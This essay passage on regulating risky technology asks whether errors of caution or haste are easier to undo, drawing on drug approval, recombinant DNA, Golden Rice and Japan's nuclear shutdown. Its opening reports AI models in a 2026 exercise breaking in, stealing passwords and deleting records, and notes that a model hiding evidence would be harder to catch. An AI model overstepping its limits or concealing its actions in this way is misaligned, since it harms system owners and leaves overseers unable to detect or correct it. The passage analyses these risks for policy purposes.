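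These incidents were largely correctable errors of haste, and they support Wildavsky to some extent because Anthropic learned from real failures what its planned tests had missed. But Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident, even though it found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. A model that did try to hide would presumably be harder to catch.

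### Recognising the last correctable step

A natural compromise is to proceed in small steps and stop when something goes wrong. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This keeps mistakes correctable only if people can solve the threshold problem, which is to recognise the last correctable step before they go past it.

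After a run of successful steps, the next step can be riskier than the first was, even though the technology as a whole is more likely to be safe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is safe at every level, and that otherwise exactly one of the next ten steps is uncorrectable, with each step equally likely to be the one. The first step then has a 5 percent chance of being uncorrectable. After nine safe steps, the chance that an uncorrectable step lies ahead has fallen from 50 to about 9 percent, but all of that risk is now in the tenth step, which makes it nearly twice as risky as the first.

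In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, each quiet year makes the next one safer. The chance of a disaster in the coming year falls from 1 percent at the start to less than 0.2 percent after 40 quiet years. They assume that a disaster, if there is going to be one, has the same chance of striking each year until it does, whatever level the technology has reached. That may be true of defects in a product that stays much the same, but it is a poor fit for a danger that begins only when AI becomes capable enough to resist control.

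In an earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo give a related reason for a hard limit on development. When a technology's harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disasters makes a company steadily more optimistic. It may always be just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They show that in such cases a simple tax on development can fail very badly, while a hard limit prevents the worst outcomes.

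In their 2026 paper, they seem to give this point less weight when they discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They write that the call seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is a reasonable judgment about the steps developers have already taken, but it is much weaker evidence about the next one.

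Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they suggest setting the hard limit low. Even a correctly set limit would become too high as training methods improved. A low limit reduces the risk of unknowingly training a dangerous system, which would be an error of haste, but it will probably also forbid some systems that would have been safe, which is an error of caution.

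Warnings from weaker systems would make the choice easier. The incidents of 2026 were such warnings, since they revealed recklessness in models that an ordinary malware filter could still hinder. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, some of the most important warnings will come too late.

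Developers also need time to notice a warning. When Anthropic found the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, it had already built Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model. If that early version had been the last point at which errors could be corrected, Anthropic would have built several more models before finding out. A speed limit must therefore allow for both the delay in noticing a problem and uncertainty about where the threshold is.

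## Have past errors of caution been noticed and undone?

Anthropic took seven months to notice the first break-in by one of its models, but once it looked, it had logs, stolen passwords and deleted records to work from. Errors of caution rarely leave that kind of evidence. Past restrictions on technology give some idea of how often and how quickly people notice that they have been too cautious.

### Victims nobody can name

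Suppose a million people have a heart disease that kills 5 percent of them each year, and a new drug would cut that to 4 percent. If a regulator holds up the drug for a year, 50,000 patients die instead of 40,000. No doctor can tell which of the 50,000 the drug would have saved, so no family has a particular reason to blame the regulator.

The victims of a bad drug can be much easier to identify than the victims of a good drug's delay. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957, caused malformations in babies that were so unusual that doctors traced them to the drug within about four years, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Very few of the victims were American, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug without better evidence, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. Officials seldom face a public hearing for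 holding up a good drug, so they have a personal reason to prefer that error.

Some errors of haste are hard to see too. The painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks, but because heart attacks are common anyway, it took clinical trials to establish the link. And people waiting for a drug sometimes make themselves visible. AIDS patients in the 1980s were often young, knew what they were dying of and were well organised. In 1988 they and their supporters besieged the FDA's headquarters, and in 1992 the agency created a faster approval route for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

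### How strict should drug approval be?

The thalidomide disaster led Congress to tighten the American rules in 1962. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now also had to prove that it worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients lost as a result. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

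Peltzman measured the loss from the missing drugs as lost consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. He supplemented this with experts' evaluations of drugs. He then compared the loss with the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. The loss was far larger, and he estimated that the law's net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

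Economists soon began to argue about the method, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it. Companies might have introduced fewer drugs after 1962 even without the law, and comparing counts from before and after can't separate its effect from other causes. The method also measures a medicine's value by what people will pay for it, which is odd because Congress passed the law in the belief that doctors and patients couldn't tell which drugs worked.

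*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) makes a stronger claim, that the FDA does more harm than good and causes more deaths than it prevents. It supports this by comparing drug approvals before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses, where doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. None of these comparisons would be possible under a worldwide ban on a technology that nobody has built yet.

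Measuring the loss didn't quickly change the policy. An essay on the Cato Institute's website says that several attempts to judge whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or too slowly met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy experts. *Peltzman Revisited* examines two later occasions when the government loosened its rules. After a 2017 change made it easier to sell generic drugs, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and patients gained more from this than they lost from reduced innovation. In 2020, faster approval of vaccines had unprecedented net benefits. The paper finds that Peltzman's work influenced the changes, more than forty years after he published it.

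The vaccines were unusual because newspapers printed the number of deaths every day while people waited for them. Congress has never repealed the 1962 requirement, and whether it was an error is still disputed. If it was, Congress or the FDA could loosen it at any time, but nobody can bring back the drugs that companies gave up on or the patients who might have taken them.

The right level of strictness may also differ from one disease to another. A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck, and regulators conventionally limit the chance of this to 2.5 percent. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked instead for the threshold that would do the least expected harm. In simplified form, the expected harm is

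The expected harm from a drug approval test is the sum of two products. The first is the chance the drug is useless, times the chance it passes, times the harm from approving it. The second is the chance the drug works, times the chance it fails, times the harm from rejecting it.

They took the relative harms from American data on the burden of disease and calculated the best threshold for 25 of the most lethal diseases. In the 2015 working paper, it was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, but only 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. By this standard, the usual threshold is much too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too hasty for prostate cancer.

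A trial large enough to detect an effective drug 80 percent of the time at the usual threshold misses 20 percent of effective drugs. With the threshold at 27.9 percent, the same trial would miss only about 1 percent, but it would also pass more than a quarter of useless drugs. If half of all candidate drugs work, the change is worthwhile as long as rejecting a good drug does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one. If only one in ten works, rejecting a good drug has to be at least about 12 times as harmful.

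So the answer depends heavily on how many candidates work, and for the deadliest cancers most of them fail. Approving useless drugs also does harm that is hard to count, since patients who take them may not join trials of better ones. The 27.9 percent figure is less certain than the general point that a single threshold for all diseases is almost certainly too strict for some of them. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the guidance's treatment of earlier evidence as information from before the study rather than as someone's subjective belief.

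### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a tumour virus, might escape from a laboratory and spread. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975, about seven months into the halt, about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment.

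The precautions lasted longer. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued strict rules based on the Asilomar agreement, and it relaxed them in stages from the end of 1978. By then scientists had found that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than by itself.

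With hindsight, most of the postponed experiments were safe enough, and postponing them was an error of caution. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake. The decision may still have been reasonable at the time, when nobody had tested the danger and a few months' delay did little harm. The halt gave scientists time to agree on precautions but produced very little evidence about the danger. They learned how small the danger was from the experiments they did afterwards.

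Scientists lifted the halt on recombinant DNA experiments quickly, largely because those who had asked for it wanted to do the experiments themselves. Politicians also reversed a halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT in July 1976, asked a panel of ordinary residents to study the question, and let the work resume with extra safeguards in February 1977.

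The lasting loss was small, and most of it came from the NIH rules rather than the halt. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to travel to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment. Genentech succeeded first, using a gene it had built from chemicals, which the rules didn't cover, and human insulin from bacteria went on sale in 1982. In the meantime, diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle.

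Critics of Asilomar complain that a small group of experts judged the risks of their own work, and that the group considered accidents but not deliberate misuse. The second complaint has some force, since the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make biological weapons with the new methods. The finding that recombinant DNA was safe applies only to the laboratory accidents the scientists had worried about.

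### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. Scientists had a prototype in 1999. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost by not introducing the rice in 2002.

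Wesseler and Zilberman measured the loss from delaying Golden Rice in India in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years of poor health. India loses about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. In their pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 a year, a little under a tenth of the total. On that assumption, India lost about 2.04 million over ten years of delay, or 1.42 million after discounting at 3 percent a year. About 74 percent of the health benefits would have been irreversible, because they came from preventing child deaths, blindness and scarred corneas, which better food later in life can't undo.

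They then used the economics of option value to ask what could have justified the wait. Suppose the government fears a hidden cost of the rice, thinks there is an even chance that the fear is groundless, and expects to find out in about ten years. In their model, waiting makes sense only if the feared cost is above $1.7 billion, which is 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. The true threshold is arguably about twice as high, because their formula counts the whole feared cost against an immediate launch, despite the even chance that it doesn't exist. Either way, the calculation shows how large a cost the government must have feared, if fear caused the delay, but not whether that fear was justified.

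The anthropologist Glenn Stone, of Washington University in St. Louis, and the rice researcher Dominic Glover deny that opponents caused the delay in Golden Rice. In WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, Stone says the rice still wasn't ready for market and that activists "have not been the problem". In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), he and Glover call the claim that it was basically ready in 2002 "silly". As late as 2017, the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the rice, said it still needed varieties suited to Asia, regulatory approval and proof that it improved people's vitamin A levels. Stone's study, based on surveys and interviews of more than 115 Philippine rice farmers, also led him and Glover to doubt economists' assumptions about how many farmers would plant it.

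They are surely right about 2002. The first version had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, compared with up to 35 in later ones. If the rice had been introduced in 2010 at the earliest, the undiscounted loss up to 2012, at 204,000 life-years a year, would fall from about 2 million life-years to about 400,000. But technical and regulatory delays are hard to separate completely. Wesseler and Zilberman mention, for example, that regulators preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that developers use as markers, and removing those genes takes a lot of time and effort. The delay was probably partly an error of caution, but a much smaller one than the best-known estimate suggests.

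The Philippines came closest to ending it. According to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local version, regulators issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by the farmers' network Masipag and Greenpeace. Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops* reports that the court's reason was the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. No crop could ever meet that standard if it were read literally, so nobody could show that the caution had gone on long enough.

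PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the order was still in force while the court considered the request, and that government projects to support the crop had stopped. In June 2026, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) referred to Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the biosafety rules, though those rulings may have been the appeals court's. Golden Rice therefore seems to have remained blocked in 2026, five years after regulators approved it.

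The restriction hasn't spread to all genetically modified crops. Philippine farmers grow genetically modified maize on 741,000 hectares, and ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved a different modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. ISAAA, which promotes such crops, has also been running workshops for judges on the precautionary principle. Masipag wants the new rice suspended too. It argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that farmers would come to depend on corporate-owned seeds. A Supreme Court ruling for Golden Rice would not help children who have already died or gone blind for lack of vitamin A.

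### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its other reactors, and power companies were burning imported coal, oil and gas instead. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less heating. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many died as a result.

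The study covered 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014 and relied on differences in when and how much prices rose across the country. The table gives some of its figures.

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household electricity price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

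Households used about 3 percent less electricity for every 10 percent rise in price. A day below freezing raised the month's death rate by about 0.7 percent compared with a mild day. Neidell and colleagues found that cold did more harm where electricity cost more, but only below freezing and mainly through heart and circulatory disease. They concluded that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, or more than 4,500 if the rest of Japan responded in the same way. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

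Neidell and colleagues' own price figures suggest that their estimate of 4,500 deaths is too high. Electricity prices rose by 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in those years. If prices in Tokyo, Hokkaido and Kansai would have risen by 14 percent anyway, the shutdown caused only about half to two-thirds of the increase there, and the national estimate falls to between 2,300 and 2,800 deaths. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and Neidell and colleagues cite separate research that found that energy-saving campaigns after the shutdown also caused deaths.

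A more basic objection is that they compare the shutdown with an accident that had already happened, when closing the other reactors could only prevent future ones. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier version of the paper, says in its abstract that the decision to stop nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident. On their figures, about 1,400 people died because of Fukushima, so the shutdown would have saved lives overall only if running the reactors had been likely to cause more than three such accidents in four years. With the lower figure of 2,300 deaths, it would still have taken nearly two.

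Japan had had one such accident in more than forty years of nuclear power, so this seems very unlikely. That accident could have been much worse if the wind had not carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. But even an accident that killed 45,000 people would have needed a 10 percent chance of happening in those four years for preventing it to justify 4,500 deaths. Stopping the reactors for urgent safety checks was reasonable, but keeping nearly all of them off for years was probably an error of caution.

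Japan began to undo its nuclear shutdown before anyone had estimated the resulting deaths. A reactor on the island of Kyushu restarted in August 2015, four years before Neidell and colleagues published the first version of their paper. People acted on the loss they could already see, the cost of fuel, which the government put at about 3.1 trillion yen a year. Restarting was slow because a new regulator had to approve each reactor, local governments expected to be consulted, and courts sometimes intervened. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were running again.

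Power companies had by then permanently retired 21 of the others, including all those at the Fukushima sites. Germany went further after the accident, closing its last three reactors in 2023 and dismantling its plants. Neidell and colleagues point out that an existing plant is cheap to run and a new one is expensive to build. A country can therefore reverse a cautious shutdown at moderate cost if it keeps the reactors in working order, but reversal is much harder once it has dismantled them.

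### What history can't settle

This section can include only errors of caution that someone noticed. Historians can't list the drugs that chemists never looked for or the crops that breeders abandoned early, so the cases here probably make people seem better at noticing such errors than they are.

The record of errors of haste has a more serious gap, because an error that killed everyone would leave no historians. If a thousand planets like Earth each took a gamble with a dangerous technology that had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, about 990 would still have historians. If the chance were 50 percent, about 500 would. Historians on every surviving planet would find that no error of haste had ever killed everyone, so they couldn't use that fact to tell which gamble their ancestors took.

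People can still learn from smaller disasters. If a technology that could kill everyone would usually kill a few million people first, then a history without such disasters is some evidence that the technology is safe. This doesn't help with a technology that could kill everyone without causing smaller disasters first.

None of the technologies in these cases could plausibly have ended humanity, except perhaps recombinant DNA, as some feared in 1974. Errors of haste with these technologies could also be corrected, sometimes faster than errors of caution. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years, but people have argued for more than sixty about whether Congress overreacted to it. So for ordinary drugs, crops and power stations, history gives little support to the idea that errors of caution are easier to undo.

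The drug case can't show how easily an error of haste with superintelligence could be corrected, but people may well be just as slow to notice excessive caution about AI. During a pause in AI, people would go without cures that nobody had yet invented, and would know even less about what they were missing than patients did in the years after 1962.
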